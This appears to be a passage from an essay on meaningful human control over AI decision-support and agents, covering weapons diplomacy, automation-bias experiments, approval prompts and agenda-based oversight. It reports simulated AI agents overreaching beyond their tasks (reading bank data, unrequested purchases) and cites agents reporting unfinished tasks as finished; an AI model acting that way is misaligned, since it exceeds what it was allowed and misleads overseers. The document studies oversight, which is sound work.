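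The adopted elements refer to "control and human judgment". Israel had preferred this order because it thought "human judgment and control" might suggest continuous control over a weapon. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. At a preparatory meeting a week later, Austria regretted the loss of important paragraphs and complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made, but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

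| Text | Power to stop | Human influence beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Cancel or suspend an unlawful attack | Choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Override an output or halt the system | None for the overseer |
| US directive, 2023 | End attacks by operator-supervised weapons | Set the period and area of an attack |
| Expert group's draft, December 2025 | Deactivate the weapon, unless it can disable itself | Limit target types, duration, area and number of attacks |

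Of these texts, only Article 14 gives the human no influence beforehand. But the rules on weapons are least demanding for someone in the officer's position. A weapon that attacks only with her approval does not need the special US review, and the expert group's limits on autonomous weapons do not seem to apply to it. She would have to rely mainly on Article 57 for the choice of weapon and method. Neither the United States nor Turkey has joined the protocol containing that article, although customary law includes a similar duty of precaution.

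Under these rules, human approval can take the place of human influence over the options, even when software does the work of Roorda's planners.

### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states supported binding rules. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the proposal needed consensus.

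Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters of the proposal weakened it to win over both countries. During the last night, the "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three they were gone.

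The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left its content and legal status open. Work on it will therefore continue, but the states have not agreed to negotiate a treaty. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) likewise reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

Consensus gives every member state a veto, and Russia's gave it far more leverage than the officer's veto gives the officer. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia said at the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applied to these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. If the conference failed, existing law would remain in place, so Russia had little to lose by refusing. The majority wanted something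 better than existing law and had to keep weakening its own proposal.

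## Evidence on how people use a power to reject

The officer in the running example reads every file and refuses when she sees a good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza's test depends on how a person reviews proposals in practice, and few real reviewers have her time or patience. Experiments on how people treat a computer's advice go back decades, and much larger recent ones involve AI agents that ask for permission.

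### Choosing a missile from a table

The US Navy planned a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. A strike could include up to 128 missiles, and when a new target appeared, an operator would have to pick a missile for it. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether the computer should recommend which missile to pick.

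Sixty-four engineering students trained for about an hour and a half, then received printed tables of missiles and targets. Each student picked a missile twice, once from a plain table and once from a table with circles that ranked the three candidates by how well they fitted the target. Half of the students also received intelligence in their briefing that the computer's formula could not take into account, which made the computer's recommendation wrong.

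Students decided faster with the ranking, but their overall accuracy did not reliably change (p = .222, so chance alone would often produce a gap that large). They made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = .024). Sharkey used this result to argue against approval requirements, but the students could pick any candidate, and the experiment compared a ranked list with an unranked one.

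The result also doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than none, since good advice may have raised the other scores. Cummings and Guerlain cite a study that tested this with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no advice, those with accurate advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse.

Cummings and Guerlain decided that their next prototype would make no recommendations. The computer would still work out which missiles had the fuel and warhead for the job, but it would show the operator all of them.

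### Friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their own answer or change it. They changed it in 23% of these rounds.

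The predicted chance that people would switch after AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for those with the least, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people most willing to defer. These figures do not measure how often the advice misled people, because switching is not an error when the advice is right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, members of the public switched to its answer about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, after adjustment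 for other differences between the groups.

The cadets were also more sensitive to evidence about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when told that it had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in training, while the description made little difference to the young members of the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain this, though they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of their practice rounds right against 52% for the public, which is close to chance, but adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference between the groups.

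The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure appears to be inflated, which weakens it as evidence of excessive rejection. It seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI, because its 516 cadet trials almost exactly match the number of easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in 44% of them). The study would have counted these cadets' unchanged answers as rejections, even though they had nothing to change. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring acceptance only where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

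### Ability and readiness

A reviewer may approve a bad proposal because she cannot tell that it is bad, or because she wants stronger evidence before she refuses. *Signal detection theory* distinguishes these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI.

In the simplest version, each proposal gives the reviewer an impression of how bad it is. Bad proposals look worse on average, but the impressions overlap, so some bad proposals look harmless and some good ones look suspicious. The reviewer rejects any proposal that looks worse than a threshold. As *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) explains, *sensitivity* (d′) is her ability to tell bad proposals from good ones, and the *criterion* (c) is where she sets the threshold.

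If *H* is the share of bad proposals she rejects and *F* is the share of acceptable proposals she rejects, then:

- d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)
- c = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means she does no better than chance, and a positive c means she leans towards approval.

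In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are impermissible. The reviewer rejects 30 of these (60%) and 95 of the rest (10%), which gives her a d′ of about 1.5. Of the 875 she approves, 20 are impermissible, so her review has cut the share of impermissible proposals from 5% to about 2.3%.

The middle row of the table repeats these numbers. The other rows keep her ability the same and change only her readiness to reject.

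| Readiness to reject | Bad proposals rejected | Acceptable proposals rejected | Bad proposals among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 35 of 966 (3.6%) |
| Medium | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 20 of 875 (2.3%) |
| High | 42 of 50 | 285 of 950 | 8 of 673 (1.2%) |

Urging her to be more suspicious would move her down the table. She would let fewer bad proposals through but block many more acceptable ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the fallback. Better information or training could raise her d′, letting her stop more bad proposals without blocking more acceptable ones.

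A reviewer's rejection rate alone is weak evidence of whether she responds to reasons. In the middle row, she rejects 125 of the 1,000 proposals. Someone who rejected 125 at random would have the same rejection rate, but about 5% of the proposals they approved would still be bad.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* also points out that an analyst judging an AI's recommendation may demand more or less evidence than one judging the case itself. As a result, two systems can lead to equally accurate decisions but different kinds of mistakes.

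### Approval prompts in AI agents

An AI agent that asks before it acts is a simple form of approval requirement. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 adults in the United States who did not work in the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

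One group of 34 people, who had to allow or deny every action, blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Their pooled answers give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 and a bias (c) of about 0.7, so as a group they could distinguish the two kinds fairly well and leaned towards approval.

Some of the participants' apparent mistakes may have been sensible, because Yan classed an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, whether or not the participant wanted it. Thirty of the 34 participants allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Only seven allowed it to announce publicly that the user was travelling. This pattern fits ordinary reasons for approving or rejecting an action better than it fits Yan's label.

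In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, people rejected far fewer dangerous commands than an automated checker did. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked in a test environment with Claude Code, a program that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

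Anthropic published these results when it made the checker the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so d′ cannot be calculated. The drop from 17% to 5% could mean that tired testers stopped noticing danger, or that dozens of harmless prompts had made them less ready to refuse.

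The difference in tasks also helps explain why Yan's participants caught so much more. They read 18 descriptions in plain language, and more than a third of the actions went too far. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could contain dozens of safe technical ones. Reviewers of a generally reliable system are in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Most of the commands in these prompts are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which describe a whole course of work rather than a single command, but Anthropic did not test why they reject plans so much more often.

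One reason may be that users often can't learn much about a command's effects from reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file may contain any instructions. Because the study examined only reports of trouble, it cannot show how often approval works.

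*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If a developer trains a system on its users' approvals, the system may learn what people are too tired to refuse. People who reject few proposals can still be supervising actively. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

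### Rejecting the right answer

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that answer. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, instead blames the display, which did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing away. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the case shows that rejecting a computer's judgement is cautious only if what happens instead is safe.

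*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a similar risk in European law. Article 14 warns only about accepting too much, so companies may design systems that encourage overseers to reject too much. The paper adds that this may suit the law's purpose of reducing the risks from AI. In the invented example, moving from medium to high readiness stops 12 more bad proposals but also 190 more acceptable ones. That trade might be reasonable for lethal strikes if waiting is safe, but not for a hospital's treatment recommendations if rejecting one leaves the patient untreated.

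### Attempts to improve the reviewer

One proposed remedy is for people to reach their own judgement before they see the advice. Both aircraft experiments had every participant do this, so they cannot show how much it helps. An experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), which Yan cites, found that making people stop and think can reduce their overreliance on AI. *Beyond AI advice* reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. This is easy to arrange when both are answering the same question, such as whether an aircraft is hostile. But an officer who had to decide what to do about an arms store before seeing the software's proposal would already be doing more than approving or rejecting it.

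Making people explain themselves also seems to help. In an early experiment that Cummings describes, 39 of 40 participants followed wrong instructions from an automated aid even though they could have checked them. The same researchers later required participants in a flight simulation to justify their strategies and results. These participants followed fewer wrong instructions, missed fewer problems when the aid gave no warning, and performed better overall. Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people tend to put in less effort in groups.

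Asking people to review fewer actions did not help in Yan's experiment. For a second group of participants, an AI model approved eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than the share blocked by people who had to review every action.

Yan's remaining group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which brought most of the decisions back to them later. They then blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed everything. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133. The study cannot show why they were more lenient. Yan also added participants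 to this group without random assignment, although the result was similar without them. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so a reviewer's feeling of control is poor evidence that her veto works.

Improving the proposals can make reviewers less likely to catch the bad ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of automation bias with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Fewer bad proposals may still get through overall. If better software cut the 50 bad proposals in the invented example to ten, and the reviewer became so trusting that she caught only two, eight would get through instead of 20. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks demand their attention.

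### Reports from Gaza and Iran

Evidence about real targeting is much weaker than evidence about coding. Israel has used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* repeats press reports that people decided on some recommendations in as little as 20 seconds and checked only that the target was male. The 20-second figure comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers whom *+972 Magazine* quoted in 2024. The Israeli military denied relying on AI to identify militants and said that its analysts must check each target independently.

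Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders would accept under Israel's rules of engagement. If so, people made an important decision before any reviewer saw a name. Requiring less confidence means each reviewer sees more mistaken targets, and even a careful reviewer will miss some.

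Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, argues that giving reviewers more time would not solve the problem. When software turns data into a finished target profile, it has already selected which features matter, and the reviewer loses the context needed to judge whether the target is lawful. Villar does not object to systems that only display information and leave the assessment to people. Her argument is legal and includes no measurements of how reviewers behaved.

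In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven system to bring information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, about 20 soldiers using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. These figures measure the speed of the whole process, not how long anyone spent on a proposal or how many proposals people refused.

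One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell why human review did not stop the strike. If outdated intelligence was the cause, a careful reviewer might have approved the strike too, like the officer whose file listed a school as a barracks. It is also possible that someone ignored a warning and nobody used the veto.

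### A perfect score

In Yan's simulated day, a participant who made no mistakes would have got exactly the right result, because the assistant proposed all 11 necessary actions and refusing the other seven did no harm. The aircraft experiments had only two possible answers, so rejecting one meant giving the other. None of these designs could detect the harm that results when nobody proposes an option such as the night strike.

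The low scores are evidence that many actual vetoes do not give people meaningful control. Horowitz and Scharre require an informed, conscious decision, and most of Anthropic's testers are very unlikely to have made one about the dangerous command. Fischer and Ravizza's test is harder to apply, because it concerns how one person decides and the experiments report averages. A catch rate of 14% could come from a few careful testers among many who skimmed, or from testers who were all careful some of the time.

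Someone who thinks a veto is enough can accept all of this and ask for shorter shifts, clearer prompts and a rule that reviewers must give reasons. These changes might raise d′ considerably, but the reviewer would still see only the options the system gave her.

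## Whether human reasons must shape the options

Clearer prompts and shorter shifts can help a reviewer catch bad proposals, but they do nothing about a good option that never reaches her. Several recent writers conclude that human control has to start earlier, when someone or something fills the option set. Their arguments share a structure:

1. People have meaningful human control over an outcome only if it answers to human reasons, which means that different reasons would have led to a different outcome.
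2. When a person can only approve or reject, the option set largely fixes the outcome.
3. Therefore human reasons must bear on the option set.

The first premise restates the tracking condition. A defender of the veto can accept it and say that the outcome already responds to human reasons, since somebody would have stopped a strike that was worse than the fallback. This reply accounts for reasons against a proposal but leaves out reasons for doing something else, like the officer's reasons for waiting until night. The argument works only if those reasons count as well.

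The second premise holds better for some decisions than for others. When two people check whether a camera has matched the right face, there are only two possible answers, so no option is left out. In the agenda-setter model, by contrast, the officer's veto only ensured that the outcome was no worse than the fallback, and the proposer chose among the outcomes that met that condition.

On a modest reading of the conclusion, some human's reasons must bear on the options, whether that person is a commander, a lawmaker or a developer. On a demanding reading, the operator who gives approval must have helped to shape the options. The two premises support only the modest reading, because the tracking condition doesn't require the reasons to be the operator's.

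### Versions of the argument

In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". They point out that the main US directive on autonomous weapons does not cover them, and they blame the assumption that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact. Most of their remedies still concern review: one accountable person for each engagement, a careful human check of every target the software generates, and readable records of its reasoning. These could help the officer judge the noon strike better, but she would still not see the night strike. They also propose testing whether a system follows its operators' intent. This comes closer to solving the problem, because the tests could reveal that the system never offers small bombs.

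The options on a screen can also limit what a person thinks of. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, extend the demand for meaningful human control from autonomous weapons to decision-support systems. These systems are designed to let operators accept, revise or reject advice, which is more than a veto, but Amoroso and colleagues doubt that people can use these powers well. Like Sharkey, they note that people tend to overlook missing information. Operators can see a list of targets but need effort to imagine a different course of action. People's judgements also tend to stay close to the first suggestion they receive, an effect called *anchoring*. An officer with the power to add a night strike might therefore never think of one. Amoroso and colleagues infer this from general research on judgement and did not test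 targeting staff.

Their two main cases concern time. The first is nuclear early warning. A missile usually hits less than half an hour after launch, and faster detection by AI might give leaders longer to think. But a single false alarm could start a nuclear war, so people would have to check each warning, which could use up the minutes gained. The second is Gaza, where the Israeli army created the time pressure itself, if press reports are right. Unnamed Israeli sources said that software had raised the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that staff felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

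Amoroso and colleagues conclude that people must be able to check what a system claims to have detected, form well-informed judgements about its recommendations, estimate the real effects of acting on them, and filter its advice. Otherwise the approval step is a "procedural façade of control". They recommend interfaces that slow people down when the stakes are high, a clear division of responsibility, and training in scepticism. But a person can only filter what the system has already produced. An attentive officer could do everything they ask even if the noon strike were the only option offered, so their requirement supports better review but not the further claim that human reasons must shape the options.

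Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that, in decisions that change a person's life, "authority operates through the formation of the option-space itself". When software turns need into a predicted cost or merit into a score, it helps to determine which futures institutions will recognise, long before anyone makes a choice. Ji borrows the idea of *opting* from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. To opt is to face a large and often irreversible decision as one's own, aware of the life one is giving up. A student who picks computer science because AI makes the field look valuable, while AI is also reorganising its entry-level jobs, may have selected an option without opting.

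Ji adds that this can happen "amid abundant options", so a longer list doesn't solve the problem by itself. Ji proposes, among other remedies, that AI systems disclose the limits of their predictions and the alternatives they make less visible. If the officer's file included a note that the software had compared no other hours, she would know what to ask about. Ji also wants institutions to repair lost alternatives by offering second chances, but that can't help someone killed in a strike.

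A machine may narrow a person's options without harm if it narrows them for reasons that the person shares. *Human autonomy with AI in the loop* (Catena, Tummolini and Santucci, 2025) argues that a recommender system can strengthen people's self-control by filtering information for them, or it can act as a remote control that restricts them. The wildfire players who did better with fewer actions to choose from are an example of the first effect. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, a short essay on AI in warfare, therefore goes too far when it says, "Losing control over choice architecture means losing control over reasoning itself."

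### Commander's intent in software

Armies already use *mission command* to guide decisions that a commander will not make in person. The commander gives a clear intent and leaves its execution to others. NATO calls this a style that "describes the 'what', without necessarily prescribing the 'how'", in a definition that appears in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*.

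In *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), an opinion piece in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, argue that a request to approve or veto a particular strike comes "far too late". By then, algorithms may have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the human few choices. Requiring approval at every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive, so they propose translating a commander's intent into constraints and weightings that guide every automated decision.

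They picture a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(*f*). Low frequencies represent what rarely changes, such as the commander's intent, policy limits and long-term aims. High frequencies represent quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(*f*), sets how strongly each part of the spectrum appears in what the system does, S(*f*). In the officer's case, a heavy weight on sparing civilians would be at the low-frequency end and last for the whole campaign, while the choice of aircraft might change by the minute.

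The weightings would help her more than the constraints. A ban on strikes near busy markets would remove the noon strike and might leave her with no options. A weight on civilian danger could move the night strike to the top of the software's list.

Annett and Giordano report no test of their model. They do not explain how to measure a frequency or how to turn a commander's words into a weighting, so for now the spectrum illustrates an idea more than it provides a method. The model also still leaves a place for human approval. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, another account of the model from INSS, an institute at the same university, calls for immediate human evaluation and approval when a system designates or attacks targets. *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) has since applied the model to the US Army's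 planning process, which comes well before any such approval.

### Oversight before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues offer the fullest philosophical version of the idea, which they call *anticipatory oversight* because people exercise it before an AI agent acts. Their imaginary AI secretary, which turned away students through a series of individually sensible refusals, might also forward an unpublished manuscript whenever a correspondent has a good reason to see it. After half a dozen such favours, confidential work has spread further than the head of the research group would allow. She would lose the benefit of having a secretary if she approved every message herself, but reviewing patterns only afterwards would be too late to keep the manuscript confidential.

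She can instead write the kind of agenda that would have given the officer the night strike. For a secretary, it might look like this:

| Part | What it settles | Possible entry for the secretary |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Keep correspondence moving, with students ahead of journalists |
| Limits | What the agent may do, and with which data and people | Send no unpublished manuscript outside the group |
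| Considerations | What to weigh when no rule settles the case | Supervision matters even at short notice |
| Triggers | When to stop and ask | Ask before declining a third student in one week |

Much of the agenda comes from the head's roles. She supervises students, belongs to an institution with rules on confidentiality, and has promised results to a funder. These roles can conflict. If a student needs urgent help on the day the funder expects a report, for instance, she has to decide which comes first. Baum and colleagues also use roles to answer Veluwenkamp's worry that reasons which hold for everyone cannot show whose control a system is under. Even if anyone would have reason to support young researchers, the head has a duty to these students because she supervises them.

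The entries are defaults that further facts can override. The secretary may decline unsolicited requests from the press, but not if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. Nobody could list every such exception in advance, so the agenda develops through a cycle:

1. *Specify.* She writes the agenda, perhaps after trying out a draft on simulated cases.
2. *Run.* The agent works within the agenda and asks her when a trigger applies.
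3. *Inspect.* She looks at what the agent did over days or weeks, and revises the agenda.

Inspection can reveal choices that the agenda left open and commitments she had never written down, as when she realises after a week of refusals how much mentoring matters to her. It also gives other people, such as the students, a chance to object. In the officer's case, someone who looked at a hundred strikes together would notice that the software always chose noon, ask why, and change the agenda.

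The software must therefore let people express reasons and exceptions, compare a long series of actions with the agenda, and change one entry without retraining the whole system. Baum and colleagues think current agents fall short. They cite a study that recorded eleven kinds of failure in live agents, including reporting unfinished tasks as finished. They conclude that nobody should yet deploy a high-risk agent that needs this kind of oversight but cannot support it.

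The triggers still allow human intervention. For example, a trigger for any daytime strike near a market would give the officer a veto where her attention is most useful.

### Who answers for the agenda

If the agent does harm anyway, the person who set its agenda owes the people affected an explanation, even if she made no mistake. Baum and colleagues call this *strict moral answerability*, and it does not imply blame. Suppose a confidential draft leaks through an exchange nobody could have foreseen. The colleague who wrote it may demand an explanation from the head of the group, who may reply that her agenda was sound, that she has an excuse, or only that she is sorry.

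The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what they did. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that an earlier opportunity is enough. The head could not have stopped this leak when it happened, but she had many chances to guard against leaks in general, including at each revision of the agenda.

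If she wrote the agenda carelessly or never inspected the results, she may be to blame. If the agenda was good and the software failed to follow it, the provider must answer for the harm. Both can be fully answerable for the same harm, so Baum and colleagues expect an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

On this account, the shopper's widow can ask whoever set the software's terms for choosing the hour of the strike why it chose that hour. She may not learn much, because that person may be unable to reconstruct which factors led to the choice. The account is also hard to apply to an army, because it covers one person who directs one or more agents, whereas commanders, lawyers, developers and suppliers share the work of targeting. Baum and colleagues say such cases need further work.

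### Commanders and their staff

Commanders have long chosen among options their staff prepared. If a general who picks one of three staff plans is in control, it may seem unfair to demand more of an officer whose plans come from software.

According to Baum and colleagues, human subordinates absorb an organisation's aims through training and daily work, and a manager can ask whether they see why something matters and correct them if they don't. A general's staff are also on his side, unlike the captain who made Jim the offer. Human reasons have therefore shaped the three plans before the general sees them. People cannot rely on the same processes with an AI agent, because it has had no professional upbringing and a conversation that seems to correct it may leave its later behaviour unchanged.

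The comparison does refute the demanding reading, since the general is in control without having written the plans. It does not refute the modest reading, which requires only that human reasons shape the options. Software would meet that requirement if it could work from a commander's intent as well as a good staff does.

### Reasons already in the system

Human reasons may seem to have shaped the software's options already, because people built it. An essay on AIhub argues that a system that appears to decide is always carrying out "objectives, constraints, and action spaces" that people chose. The essay makes this point against companies that blame a failure on "autonomous behavior" and name nobody responsible. It is right for that purpose, because there is always someone who can be asked about the failure.

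But a human cause is different from a human reason. People caused the gap in the training data that kept small bombs out of the proposals the officer received, though the gap did not track anyone's reasons.

The reasons in a system can also come from too few people. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) argues that control over medical AI requires attention to power and injustice in how people develop and use it. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) takes from that paper the point that formal participation is not enough if a system admits only the preferences its model can recognise. For example, a patient who can tick boxes but cannot report the symptom that worries her has little influence, even though she has taken part.

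### Reasons that form along the way

People often cannot say in advance what they want, and this is normal in work with generative AI, which Cao studies. An illustrator may start with a vague idea, see an unexpected image, and only then discover what she wanted to express. If she had to follow an agenda set on the first day, she would be working toward an aim she no longer has.

Baum and colleagues can reply that they never asked for a complete statement. The head of the research group writes down what she can state now, in a form she can revise later. Cao wants more than revision between rounds. A system that predicts what a user will like from what she liked before can trap her in a loop, where she accepts familiar results, the system learns from her acceptance, and the next results are even more familiar. Cao therefore sets four conditions: creators' reasons must be able to change during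 the work, creators must be able to reflect on the change, the change must affect what comes next, and creators must be able to start a direction that the system never offered.

Cao is concerned with authorship, and only part of the lesson applies to the officer. An illustrator can welcome a new taste she got from a machine, but an officer who has come to accept more danger to civilians because the software keeps proposing it has good reason to distrust the change. An agenda helps her because it records what she thought before the proposals began. It cannot settle a choice like the one among five acceptable strikes, where she has no preference until she commits herself. At most, it can include a rule that the software stop and show her all five.

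### A feeling of control

A written agenda and a schedule of inspections look like control even when they change nothing. Baum and colleagues concede that their proposal could become such a pretence, and claim only that their requirements make it easier to detect. They also concede that the cycle takes time and attention, and that employers, funders and regulators may dictate part of the agenda.

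In Yan's experiment, participants who set rules beforehand blocked less overreach than those who reviewed every action, which adds to the worry. Their rules were crude, though, and mostly postponed the decision. An agenda with priorities and considerations might do better, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

People can test whether human reasons shape a particular system's proposals by changing one entry in the agenda, such as the weight on civilian danger. If the proposals stay the same, the agenda is not shaping them.

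### The regress

Requiring human reasons to shape the options may lead to an infinite regress, because whoever chose the agenda also chose it from a set of options. For example, a commander might set the weight on civilian danger by picking one of three settings that a supplier devised. The supplier chose those three from a wider range, which somebody else had drawn up, and so on without end.

The demanding reading invites this regress because it requires people to help devise every set of options. The modest reading requires only that the options would change if the relevant human reasons changed. If the commander finds all three settings too permissive and can get the supplier to add a fourth, his reasons shape the options, no matter who devised the first three. Fischer and Ravizza's theory avoids a similar regress by requiring only that people have taken responsibility for their way of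 deciding, not that they created it from nothing.

The modest form of the argument therefore succeeds. Someone's reasons must be able to change what the software proposes, but that person need not be the officer. The system can be under meaningful human control even if she has only a veto, provided that other people keep its options responsive to human reasons, since her veto does not.

### Powers short of writing the agenda

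Most people in the officer's position will never write an agenda, but smaller powers could still let their reasons shape the options. In the earlier example, the officer's ideal was a total force of 6, the fallback was 3, and the strategic system proposed 9. Asking for another proposal gained her nothing when both sides knew how many rounds there would be.

Suppose instead that she can reject a proposal with a reason that binds the next one. "Use less force" is a poor reason, because a system that expected it could first propose well above 9 and then come down to 9. "Nothing above 6 is needed" is a good one, because the system must then propose 6. This works like a ceiling on force, but she does not have to guess beforehand which way the system's aims differ from hers, because she can see that from the first proposal.

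Cao counts a rejection as control only if it changes what the system does next. A rejection in an ordinary AI tool may not do this. Cao observes that a user can reject an image and find that later ones drift back to the same default style.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a power of this kind in an invented scenario. An analyst asks a system for ways to strike a target, and the system pairs aircraft with weapons to limit the danger to civilians. The target then prepares to move, so the analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft already in the area. The system returns a revised plan with a new estimate of civilian harm and a warning that the available weapon has a larger blast radius. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the risk that the target escapes. The analyst's reason shaped the new options, but that reason was speed, and the resulting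 plan was more dangerous. Binding a system to a person's reasons only ensures that it considers the concerns she remembers to state.

Adding an option of her own gives the officer the most power and asks the most of her, because she has to think of the option first. The night strike shows how the powers differ:

| Power | What she has to know | When she gets the night strike |
|---|---|---|
| Veto over one proposal | Whether the noon strike is better than none | Never |
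| Asking for alternatives | That something better may exist | If the software happens to propose it |
| Rejecting with a binding reason | What is wrong with the noon strike | If the software is able to generate it |
| Adding an option | That a night strike is possible | If she thinks of it in time |

The binding reason is probably the best of these for a busy reviewer. She can see from the file that shoppers will be in the street at noon and object to that without knowing anything about the alternatives.

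### Correcting the machine before it proposes anything

A person could also step in before the AI makes its first proposal. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) presents a tool that shows users how an AI system has understood their request before it produces an image, story or video. The tool is meant to prevent anchoring, in which a user who has seen a polished picture tends to edit it instead of pursuing her own idea.

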